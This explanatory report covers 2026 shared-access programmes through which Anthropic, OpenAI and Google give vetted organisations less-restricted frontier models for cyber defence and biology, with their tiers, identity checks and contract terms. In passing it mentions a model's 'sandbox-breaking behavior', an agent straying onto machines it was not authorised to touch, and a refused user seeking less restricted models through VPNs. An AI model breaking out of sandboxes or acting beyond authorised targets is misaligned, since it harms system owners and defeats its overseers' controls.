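# Shared access to frontier AI models and the contract safeguards it needs

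## What is a shared-access arrangement for a frontier model?

A shared-access arrangement is a programme or agreement through which an AI developer lets many separate organisations use one restricted model under common terms. The model is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The participants are the organisations, and in some programmes the individuals, that the developer admits. They include banks, software makers, power and water companies, security firms and government agencies. These arrangements multiplied during 2026, mostly for cyber defence and to a lesser extent for biology. Three American companies run the main ones: Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google.

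A shared-access arrangement lets selected outsiders make requests that a frontier model's built-in safeguards would block for the public, and holds them to conditions in return. It falls between general release and no release. A general release lets anyone who pays use the model, and the developer relies on the safeguards to block dangerous requests. If the model isn't released, only the developer's staff and testers can use it.

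The technical difference between the public and the restricted product can be small. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic sells to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it keeps for vetted organisations, share one underlying model, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In Fable, automated filters block requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points), attack code and most biology research, and another Claude model answers instead. Mythos participants mostly gain permission to use the model for such work. Other restricted models differ from anything on public sale. OpenAI, for example, trained a separate variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to refuse less security work.

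A developer can also sell a restricted model's results without giving the buyer direct access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, runs Mythos over a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the worst risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that the risk falls sharply when the user receives only a patch or an alert. Shared access in the full sense means direct access, so it carries the higher risk.

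### Dual-use work

Restricting a model is hard because dangerous requests can look the same as useful ones. Suppose that a hospital's security team suspects a flaw in the server that holds its patient records, and asks the model for a short program that uses the flaw to break in. If the program works, the team knows that the flaw is real, can justify shutting the server down for an evening to repair it, and can run the program again afterwards to check the repair. A thief could make much the same request and use the same program to attack every other hospital that runs that server.

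This is dual-use work, meaning it serves defence or research but could also serve an attacker. The text of a request doesn't establish who is asking, who owns the server or where the program goes next, so a filter that reads only the request must either refuse both the legitimate user and the attacker or help both. A developer can check identity before it grants access and cover the other two points in a contract that binds the participant.

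AppSec Santa (2026), an application security newsletter, carried one researcher's account of being blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved by the company that afternoon. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage cyber operations, with 50 trials under each setting. Under the public safeguards, every trial ended at the first prompt. Under the settings for approved penetration testers, none was blocked, and the model completed 34 of the 50. The figures are Anthropic's own, but the gap is wide enough to show that approval gives users a real capability.

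### The parties and their contracts

The developer makes the model and sets the main terms. Many participants reach the model through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that offers it as part of its cloud service. The participant's staff type the requests, its contractors may test its systems, and its customers may receive the results. Customers and contractors usually have no contract with the developer, so the participant has to pass on any rule meant for them.

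Several layers of contract join these parties, and the public rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* show most of them. The base layer is the standard service agreement that any business customer accepts. It comes with the usage policy, which lists what no customer may do with the models and which Anthropic still applies in full to participants. An applicant then accepts the programme's own terms, which work as an addendum to the standard contract and apply only to the restricted access.

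A participant that wants to use the model for its own customers needs a separate approval for each product or service and must also accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Use by or for a participant's customers or contractors is called downstream use. The usual way to control it is a flow-down clause, which requires the participant to bind those customers and contractors to the same duties. Under Anthropic's programme, a company that relies on outside testers should instead have the testing firm apply in its own name, so that the firm becomes a participant itself.

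The cloud host adds its own requirements. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, a participant must accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. To get a Mythos model through a cloud host, a customer with a committed Anthropic contract fills in a form and then accepts a private offer in the host's marketplace.

Loosening one layer of safeguards does not change the others. Admission to the cyber programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a security firm that asks the model about research biology will face the same blocks as before.

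A monitoring requirement in a developer's terms works on a cloud host only if the host has built the tools to support it. By default, Anthropic requires that a person be able to review requests that its automated systems flag, but Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support this. For now, Anthropic has therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations exempt from its data retention rules.

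A host can also bring in participants the developer could not easily serve alone. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 for verified American public-sector teams in AWS GovCloud (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). US citizens operate this part of Amazon's cloud, and it can hold work subject to US arms-export rules.

### Three forms

Arrangements differ most in who picks the participants and who writes the terms.

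In an invited group, the developer approaches organisations whose software or services matter to many others and admits them on terms it has drafted. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began this way. Google's Fairwind Program is similar. Google selects government agencies, infrastructure operators and core technology platforms, and had more than 650 partners by September 2026, according to Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence with Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Google bars these partners from reselling or sharing their access, as Business Today noted in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

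In an open application programme, the developer publishes conditions and anyone who thinks they meet them may apply, rather than waiting to be invited. Such programmes usually have access tiers, which are levels of permission that determine which requests the model will answer for a given participant. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and the current version of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program take this form. An open programme can grow far larger than an invited group because the developer does not have to seek out each participant, but it depends much more on how well the applicants are checked.

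The remaining form is a contract that a group or a public buyer negotiates on behalf of many users. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI and the US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, announced a multi-year agreement. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense for federal, state, local, and tribal* describes free licences (normally $15 per user per month), half-price usage, and more support for public-sector cyber defenders. Most of these terms concern ordinary products, so the agreement is better evidence of a public buyer's bargaining power than of how such a buyer would handle a restricted model.

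NATO is closer to the restricted case. OpenAI said in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* that it works with the alliance's Communications and Information Agency to give NATO's core institutions its advanced cyber models, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use) in a month. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, the agency's head, Dylan Browne, said that what NATO learns about its usage will help it to "evaluate competing solutions" and make purchasing decisions. Few participants acting alone could influence a developer much by saying the same.

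### How the programmes grew in 2026

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The pilot used automated identity checks.

The arrangement that made the form widely known followed on 7 April. Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which by the company's account had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*. Instead it launched Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 12 launch partners, Anthropic itself among them:

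- Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple and NVIDIA
- Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic

More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants could reach the model directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, three launch partners that also served as cloud hosts for the others.

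OpenAI responded within a week, offering broader access. On 14 April it said it would extend Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, add tiers for users willing to verify more about themselves, and offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. At about the same time, Anthropic opened the first version of its Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams fewer blocks on Claude Opus and Sonnet, models already on general sale. Mythos remained available only through Glasswing.

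On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, which improved its coverage of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need tools of this strength. Glasswing then had about 200 members, so an invited group could not be the final arrangement.

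A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic split the product in two, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public with cyber and biology safeguards and letting Glasswing members upgrade to Claude Mythos 5. CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* reported that the company wanted to widen Mythos access through a more systematic programme. Later that month, a US export-control order interrupted access to both models, and Anthropic afterwards restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

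Developers announced several programmes in quick succession from August. OpenAI divided Daybreak, its security project, into a Blue and a Red tier and announced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved users only, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Liu described applying for the cybersecurity programme in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. On 2 September, Flynn (2026) introduced Google's Fairwind in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services.

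Google had previously restricted access to a specialised cyber model. On 30 September it also restricted its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, releasing it first to selected defenders in Fairwind, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

On 6 October, Anthropic merged its two cyber schemes into one programme with three tiers, each of which includes Mythos 5.1 and later models (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). CNA reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* that Glasswing's invited members moved into the most permissive tier of the new application-based programme. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) added a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport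 networks.

The pattern continued through the end of the year. On 5 November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Customers get direct access through its cyber and life sciences verification programmes, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools in wider* reported that Google had promised Japanese agencies, banks and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. At Amazon's re:Invent conference, around the start of December, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Cyber for Bedrock and up to $25 million in credits, with $50,000 for each eligible organisation. The credits will expire on 31 March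 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative, AI Takes Centre Stage In*.

### Why developers restrict a model

Anthropic's first argument, made when it launched Glasswing, was that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and that defenders should have time to find and fix flaws before then. In June, it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months.

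The head start helps only to the extent that defenders fix flaws during it. Anthropic has said that models now find flaws faster than people can check, report and fix them. In October it conceded that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities without yet achieving "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Some security researchers also doubt that attackers are waiting. According to The Vanguard USA, they complain that the limits on OpenAI's defender tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

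Developers also say that their safeguards are not ready. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing capabilities at Argon's level "requires a phased approach", and Google intends to use early testers' feedback to strengthen the safeguards, BOL News reported in *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone.

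Seven days later Fable 5 was on sale. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), remarked on how fast the company had moved from a model fit for only a handful of organisations to a public version, and it is fair to ask how firm the original judgment was. A reasonable answer is that Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5 shipped with strong ones. They blocked dual-use cyber work whether the request came from a hospital team or a thief, so legitimate defenders needed another form of access. The safeguards have taken longer to become precise. In early testing Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than the version before it, and Anthropic says that its protection is no weaker.

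Sceptics argue that restricting access to a model is also marketing, because a model too dangerous to sell gets attention that an ordinary launch does not. In this case, the attention mattered commercially. When Fortune revealed the existence of Mythos in March, shares in several large security companies fell by between 5% and 11%. By June Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and was competing with OpenAI to go public first. OpenAI's conduct gave sceptics another argument. It had mocked Anthropic for limiting Mythos before restricting its own cyber model, according to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa.

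None of this establishes a motive, and the prices count against the simplest version of the claim, that Anthropic is selling exclusivity. Anthropic listed Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, the same as its public twin. A company selling exclusivity would presumably charge extra for it. Any gain from scarcity has to come through reputation and through customers who arrive for the restricted model and stay for the company's other products, which is much harder to measure.

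TecnoAndroid's *Google Fairwind Program*, an Italian commentary, raises a different objection, which applies whatever the motive. It accepts that a smaller circle of users lowers the risk of abuse, but complains that a company decides in private who may defend themselves with the better tool, under no public rule and with no appeal for the hospitals and small towns left outside. Open application programmes partly address this complaint because their conditions are public. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, but it still makes the decision itself and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

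## Who is admitted, and what must they prove?

To join a shared-access arrangement, an applicant must show who it is and what security work it does, and state that it can keep others from using its access. The developer asks for more proof as the permissions grow. It also judges whether the proof is good enough, which gives it influence over the security industry. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), competitive advantage in security used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Admission has even become trade news, as in Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026), which reports one security company's acceptance into Anthropic's programme.

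### From application to named users

Anthropic publishes detailed admission rules for its Cyber Verification Program. The programme had a single level of access until Anthropic revised the rules on 6 October 2026. An applicant described its work, and Anthropic, if satisfied, relaxed the safeguards on the applicant's account. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September to an applicant at Fintable, for example, Anthropic lifted the default blocks on basic penetration testing, red teaming (attacking an organisation as a real intruder would, to test its defences) and bug bounty work (finding flaws for a reward from the software's owner). The approval covered one Anthropic organisation (a customer account with its own ID), so a company with several accounts had to apply for each.

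That limit remains under the October rules. An owner or administrator files one application, from the account the team will use. A company may also have an account on the Claude Console, the site for customers whose own software calls the model. Anthropic treats the Claude and Console accounts as separate organisations, so approval for one does not cover the other.

The applicant then verifies as an individual or as a business. An individual needs a government photo ID (the physical document, not a photocopy) and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation needs these too, along with its legal name, address and registration number. The choice matters because an individual can get only the lowest tier, and Anthropic does not let applicants edit or cancel an application after sending it.

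Next the applicant describes what the team does and how it will use Claude, and supplies any documents the tier requires. The applicant must also make an attestation, a formal statement that the organisation has certain security controls in place. Finally, it accepts the programme's terms.

Approval alone usually doesn't give employees access. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that the company issues a "grant" to the organisation, which an administrator must then attach to a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members. In the cyber programme, this can't be the default workspace. Customers on Claude Enterprise assign the grant to a role instead. On the smaller Team plan, access turns on for every user and the customer can't limit it to some of them, so accountants who share a plan with security staff get the same permissions.

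### The three tiers

Anthropic sets these conditions for its access tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations on Enterprise or Console accounts | Organisations on Enterprise or Console accounts |
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing attack tools and exploits | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
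| Users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; organisation-controlled devices; outbound network controls; background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
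| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Most of these controls guard against stolen access. An access key is a string of characters that works as a password for software, and a thief who copies one can use the model as the participant. A phishing-resistant login adds a step, such as a hardware key, that a fake login page cannot capture. Anthropic also requires this kind of login for Defense Access from 15 December 2026. Outbound network controls limit where a participant's machines can send data. Background checks instead address employees who have legitimate access and intend to abuse it.

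Defense Access calls for no documents beyond the identity check and the description of the work. Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence, and what they need depends on what kind of team they are:

- An in-house red team needs proof that its organisation has a real security programme. It can use the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report (both the work of outside auditors), or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. It must name the team and its lead, give a rough headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs one proof of competence: offensive security certifications, public research or talks, or a redacted report of an internal test.
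- A security or testing firm needs one item in its own name. It may be a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, or authority to assign entries in that list. Full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST.
- A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
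- A government red team gives the same details of its team, confirmation of authorised testing and proof of competence as an in-house team, but does not have to document a security programme.

Specialized Access is meant for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test these systems and must list the activities they cannot carry out with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Its published rules do not name an agency or specify whether the government can veto an applicant. An operator outside the United States would presumably want to know both before describing its grid's weak points.

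An applicant for either upper tier who qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest.

### A power company and its testing firm

Suppose a power company has 60 people in security operations and eight on an in-house red team. It also pays an outside firm to attack its systems twice a year. The company has a Claude Enterprise account, so it can apply for any tier.

The 60 people in security operations need Defense Access. They investigate alerts, take malware apart and check whether a newly reported flaw affects the company's servers. The tier has no default user limit, so the company won't have to apply again if it later adds developers who do security work.

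The red team needs Red Team Access because its job is to break in. The company operates critical infrastructure, so it can prove its security programme by citing the security duties its sector already imposes, but it must also supply its listing in the sector's registry. It names the team of eight and its lead, and confirms that a responsible manager approves every test. If one of the eight leaves, an administrator can add a replacement without a new application if the new person belongs to the named team and meets the security requirements.

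Whether the red team also needs Specialized Access depends on what it attacks. Anthropic gives power grids as an example of that tier's targets, but says that most critical infrastructure organisations do not need the tier and that operating such infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone. Red Team Access should cover a test of the billing system or the office network, but a test of the equipment that opens and closes circuit breakers may need more. The company should start with Red Team Access and record each authorised task that the model refuses, because Anthropic asks for such a list in the Specialized application. It should also count its organisation administrators, because on the Console each one takes up a seat in the two upper tiers. With 10 administrators, the company would have room for only 15 testers under the Specialized limit of 25.

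The outside testing firm can't use the power company's spare seats, because Anthropic lets the company add only people from the team it named. It makes sense for the testing firm to apply for itself, because it is the one that can carry out what the application promises. The power company can attest to background checks on its own employees and to control of its own laptops, but it has no sound basis for attesting to another firm's staff and equipment.

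The firm therefore applies for Red Team Access, offering evidence such as its CREST accreditation. That approval covers its internal work, but the firm needs a second approval to serve clients. Anthropic aims to decide requests for the second approval in about a week. If the firm waits for its tier before making that request, it should expect the whole process to take about three weeks, even if Anthropic meets both targets. If the power company wants the firm to attack the grid controls with techniques that Red Team Access blocks, the firm will also need its own Specialized Access.

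### How OpenAI and Project Glasswing chose participants

Organisations apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber by submitting an intake form, which covers the organisation, its main contact, its existing relationship with OpenAI and the intended professional use. The applicant then goes through an identity check that includes a government ID. The person who signs must have authority to do so and must already have every internal approval the company needs.

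That person certifies that the answers are accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, after proper inquiry. The addendum is stricter, because in it the customer warrants that the information is "true and correct in all respects", with no allowance for an honest mistake. The customer also agrees that it commits a material breach if it gives false or misleading information or fails to report in writing that an answer has gone out of date. A company that filled in the form correctly in May could therefore be in breach by September if its use of the model has changed and it hasn't told OpenAI. A participant needs someone to keep the answers current.

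Anthropic lists acceptable documents, whereas OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the considerations that OpenAI weighs: identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last concerns usefulness more than safety, and would seem to favour a company whose tools protect thousands of customers over a single hospital that is just as trustworthy. The result is also harder for an applicant to predict than under Anthropic's lists, although someone with unusual experience and no certificates may find it easier to make a case.

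By June 2026 OpenAI had access tiers similar to Anthropic's later ones. Verified defenders used GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks for work such as malware analysis. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for narrower tasks, including authorised red teaming, and required stronger verification. OpenAI said that no contract or purchase could guarantee access to it. OpenAI limits the programme's government version to defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. Contractors and security vendors may use that version only to support the same work.

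Anthropic chose Glasswing's members by the damage that an attack on them could do. When it expanded the group in June, it said that a successful attack on any of the new partners' code could be catastrophic. It estimated that an attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people, but its announcement didn't explain how it reached that figure. Many were vendors, companies or nonprofits that maintain code other organisations rely on. This criterion can favour a small nonprofit over a large company if enough of the world runs the nonprofit's software.

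Selecting organisations by potential damage is reasonable when a developer has 150 places to give out and wants them to do the most good. It does not show whether an organisation will look after the model properly, which Glasswing's security requirements had to cover separately. It also does not suit ordinary defenders. A regional power company with two million customers would look unimportant beside most of Glasswing's members, yet it can get Defense Access in about two days under the October rules.

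### Access for biologists

Anthropic runs a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it said that it had developed the programme with the US government to give scientists access to the advanced biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1, and that it expected to begin enrolling them soon. The government therefore helped design the whole biology programme, whereas its published role in cybersecurity is reviewing applications for the top tier.

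Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* requires the person who registers for its team plan to be a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or the equivalent. That is a sensible test for ordinary subscriptions, but it would be a weak one for dual-use biology, because a laboratory head's title is little evidence of how safely the laboratory handles dangerous organisms.

OpenAI's criteria for biology put more weight on the institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* limits access to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI says it considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. An independent researcher can get a cyber tier from Anthropic but would not qualify for this program.

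In cybersecurity, written permission from a server's owner settles whether a test is legitimate. Biology also lacks this kind of proof, because nobody owns an influenza virus in a way that would let their consent make an experiment acceptable. The developer has to rely on the institution's own safety review and on its judgment of the project, both of which are harder to check than written permission.

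### What identity checks and attestations can show

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company. This makes it harder for a banned user to return under the same name and gives the developer a party to hold to the contract, but the check does not show what the user intends to do.

*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which researchers sought help with dual-use biology. In May, a user affiliated with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. An affiliation check would have confirmed that this person worked at a research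 institute, but not what they intended. Nothing in Leong's account suggests that these users had passed through a verification programme, so the cases do not show that vetting fails. They do show that genuine scientists make requests that a developer considers dangerous, and Anthropic stressed how hard it is to identify intent when vaccine research uses many of the same methods.

Evidence of professional work is stronger, but some kinds are much better than others. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the page of the body that issued a certificate, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A recent CVE credit is fairly strong by this standard, because anyone can look it up and it suggests that the firm found a real flaw and saw it reported. An offensive security certificate proves skill, which a criminal may also have.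 A redacted test report is weaker still, because the redaction may remove the name of the client who could confirm that the test took place. The rule that a smaller firm must have existed for a year should stop someone who set up a company last week to gain access, but not someone who planned ahead.

An attestation is only the applicant's word, but software can check parts of it. On the Console, a workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's requirements, and Anthropic applies a grant only to traffic from workspaces that do. The limit on the life of access keys works this way, so a participant who promises short-lived keys but forgets to use them loses access. But Anthropic cannot see from the Console whether a company ran background checks or whether a tester's laptop belongs to the company. For these controls, the attestation mainly establishes responsibility, because a participant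 whose statement turns out to be false can't claim that it never agreed to the requirement. A company can also sign in good faith and be wrong, for instance because a manager let a contractor use a personal laptop.

The most serious gap concerns permission to attack a particular system. Permission covers a single test, and most tests happen long after admission. In-house and government teams confirm in their applications that someone approves each test in advance. Anthropic's list of evidence for testing firms does not include this confirmation, although the tier allows only authorised tests and these firms routinely attack other people's systems. Even an applicant's confirmation is only a promise about future conduct, and a tester with valid access could still use the model against a system whose owner never agreed. A developer could ask for the signed permission and a list of targets before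 each test, but this would mean collecting confidential details about the participant's clients and slowing down urgent work.

OpenAI says on its intake form that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse and that they work alongside its other cyber safeguards. This seems fair, since admission checks remove applicants who cannot produce a credible identity or professional record, but the developer still has to watch what the rest do with the model.

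### Delays and mistaken blocks

Checks also delay people who ought to pass. Anthropic says that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and that applicants need not reapply or contact support. In the meantime it grants a lower tier, Defense Access, which helps some of them. An in-house team can use it to confirm reported flaws. A penetration testing firm benefits less, because Defense Access does not include developing exploits, which is the work the firm applied to do. AppSec Santa's researcher was back at work the same afternoon, much sooner than such a firm can now expect.

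Anthropic warns that approved participants may still be refused help with work that their tier allows, while it tries to reduce false alarms. It advises them to check that an administrator has assigned their access, that they are in the right workspace and that the task falls within their tier. OpenAI gives similar advice, and asks participants whose clearly defensive requests were blocked to send support the exact message, the model, the time and a short redacted description of the task. Both companies thus leave participants to rule out their own mistakes first, which is reasonable on an ordinary working day but much less so during an attack.

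Anthropic recommends that rejected applicants reapply mainly if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. Large organisations will usually already have an audit certificate or an annual report. A two-person testing firm in its first year cannot qualify through the smaller-firm list, however good its testers are, and must first earn something like a CVE credit.

Even by the quickest route, Defense Access, a hospital that applies during a break-in should expect to wait about two days for a decision. If it uses Claude through a cloud host, access to the Mythos models starts about five business days after the decision. Operators of essential services therefore have good reason to apply before they need the model.

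## What may participants do with the model, and may they serve others with it?

A participant may generally use a restricted model for its own security work, on systems that it owns or has permission to test. Both OpenAI and Anthropic require further approval before a participant uses the model to serve customers. This requirement matters a great deal to security firms, whose main business is testing clients' systems by attacking them, but hardly affects a bank that checks its own servers.

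### OpenAI's use clause

OpenAI sets its conditions in the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, which it attaches to the intake form. The addendum and the customer's answers on the form become part of the customer's main contract, which for most customers is OpenAI's published Services Agreement. A company that has signed its own enterprise agreement keeps that instead, and a customer on Amazon Bedrock has a version written for that service. Two participants can therefore have the same cyber rules but different terms on everything else.

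The main contract gives customers more freedom than the addendum does. The version that the US General Services Administration approved in April makes a customer responsible for people who use the model through the customer's own application (OpenAI, 2026), which implies that a customer may build one for others. The customer may not resell or lease its account. The addendum allows a customer to use the restricted access only "to enable its own personnel to engage in Approved Use Cases".

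An approved use must be "legitimate, defensive, and authorized". OpenAI's examples are security testing, vulnerability research and defensive readiness. Suppose an intelligence agency buys a router and asks the model for a way to break into it. The agency has authority over the router in its laboratory, but if it plans to attack the same type of router abroad, its purpose isn't defensive, so the use doesn't qualify.

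OpenAI forbids what it calls cyber abuse, which includes unauthorised access, exploitation, credential theft, malware, data exfiltration (copying data out of a system), social engineering (tricking people into giving access), evasion, lateral movement (going from one machine to others on the same network) and denial of service (overloading a system until it stops working). Helping sanctioned entities or known malicious actors also counts. OpenAI exempts research, education, incident response and authorised security testing, but only if the activity does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give usable help for abuse.

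The permission depends on approved credentials, meaning the organisation's ID, its access keys and the IDs of particular users. Only staff with a valid need may have access, and the customer is responsible for everything done under the credentials. The clause has no exception for steps the model takes on its own, so the customer is responsible even if an AI agent moves from the test server onto someone else's machine.

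The customer may not give the credentials to a third party. It also may not share or sell access to the model's capabilities without OpenAI's "express prior written consent". The second ban covers a company that keeps its credentials private but runs a website that passes strangers' requests to the model.

The addendum does not define "personnel". The term clearly covers employees and excludes outside firms, but it is unclear whether it covers a freelance tester who has worked in the company's office for two years. A participant that relies on such people should ask OpenAI before giving them access.

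Many security companies also run ordinary products on OpenAI's models, and must keep the two kinds of use apart. In June, OpenAI told participants to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. By November it could switch on the restricted access for single projects, so a company could keep its customer-facing software in the same organisation. It warns in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* that enabling a project does not make customer-facing use acceptable. (Daybreak is now the name of the whole programme.)

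### The government version

OpenAI asks applicants on its intake form, now called *Request Daybreak Access*, whether they are a government body or directly support work for one. Organisations it approves for the government version accept additional, narrower terms. They may not use it for general corporate security, commercial product development, resale, customer-facing traffic or any other downstream use. They also may not proxy it (pass other people's requests through to the model) or embed it (build it into a product).

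Under these terms, the same people might need separate access for different parts of their work. A defence contractor may use the government version to protect an agency's network if that work falls within the approved scope. It cannot use that access to protect its own payroll system, although an ordinary participant could protect its own under the standard addendum. To do so, the contractor would need ordinary access as well.

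The government terms also ban phishing, data exfiltration and offensive operations, and the list itself has no exception for authorised tests. Red teams often send fake phishing emails to their own organisation's staff to see who clicks. OpenAI presumably means to ban only real phishing, because the same terms say the programme is for lawful, authorised defensive work. An agency that runs such exercises should still get OpenAI to confirm this in writing.

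### Approval to serve customers

On its help pages, OpenAI allows participants to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation. But its onboarding guide defines internal use as the participant's "own authorized team's work" and excludes "externally offered security services", so a signed letter from a client is not enough for a firm that sells testing. The permission still seems to cover a company that tests a supplier it depends on, with the supplier's agreement.

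Firms that sell security work must go through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. When it began in June, partners could use GPT-5.5 in their security products and services, but only the partners had direct access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reported that by August the partners included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare.

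OpenAI offers two ways to partner. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into a tool that its customers already use, with bounded workflows and curated outputs. In a managed service, trained partner staff operate the model and customers receive the outcome. OpenAI's engineers help build and validate the offering, including its safeguards, before launch. Applying does not guarantee a place, because the application form, *Become a Daybreak partner*, only registers interest for a "future phase" of the programme. The form also invites firms to "co-sell" with OpenAI, so the programme has a commercial purpose as well as controlling risk.

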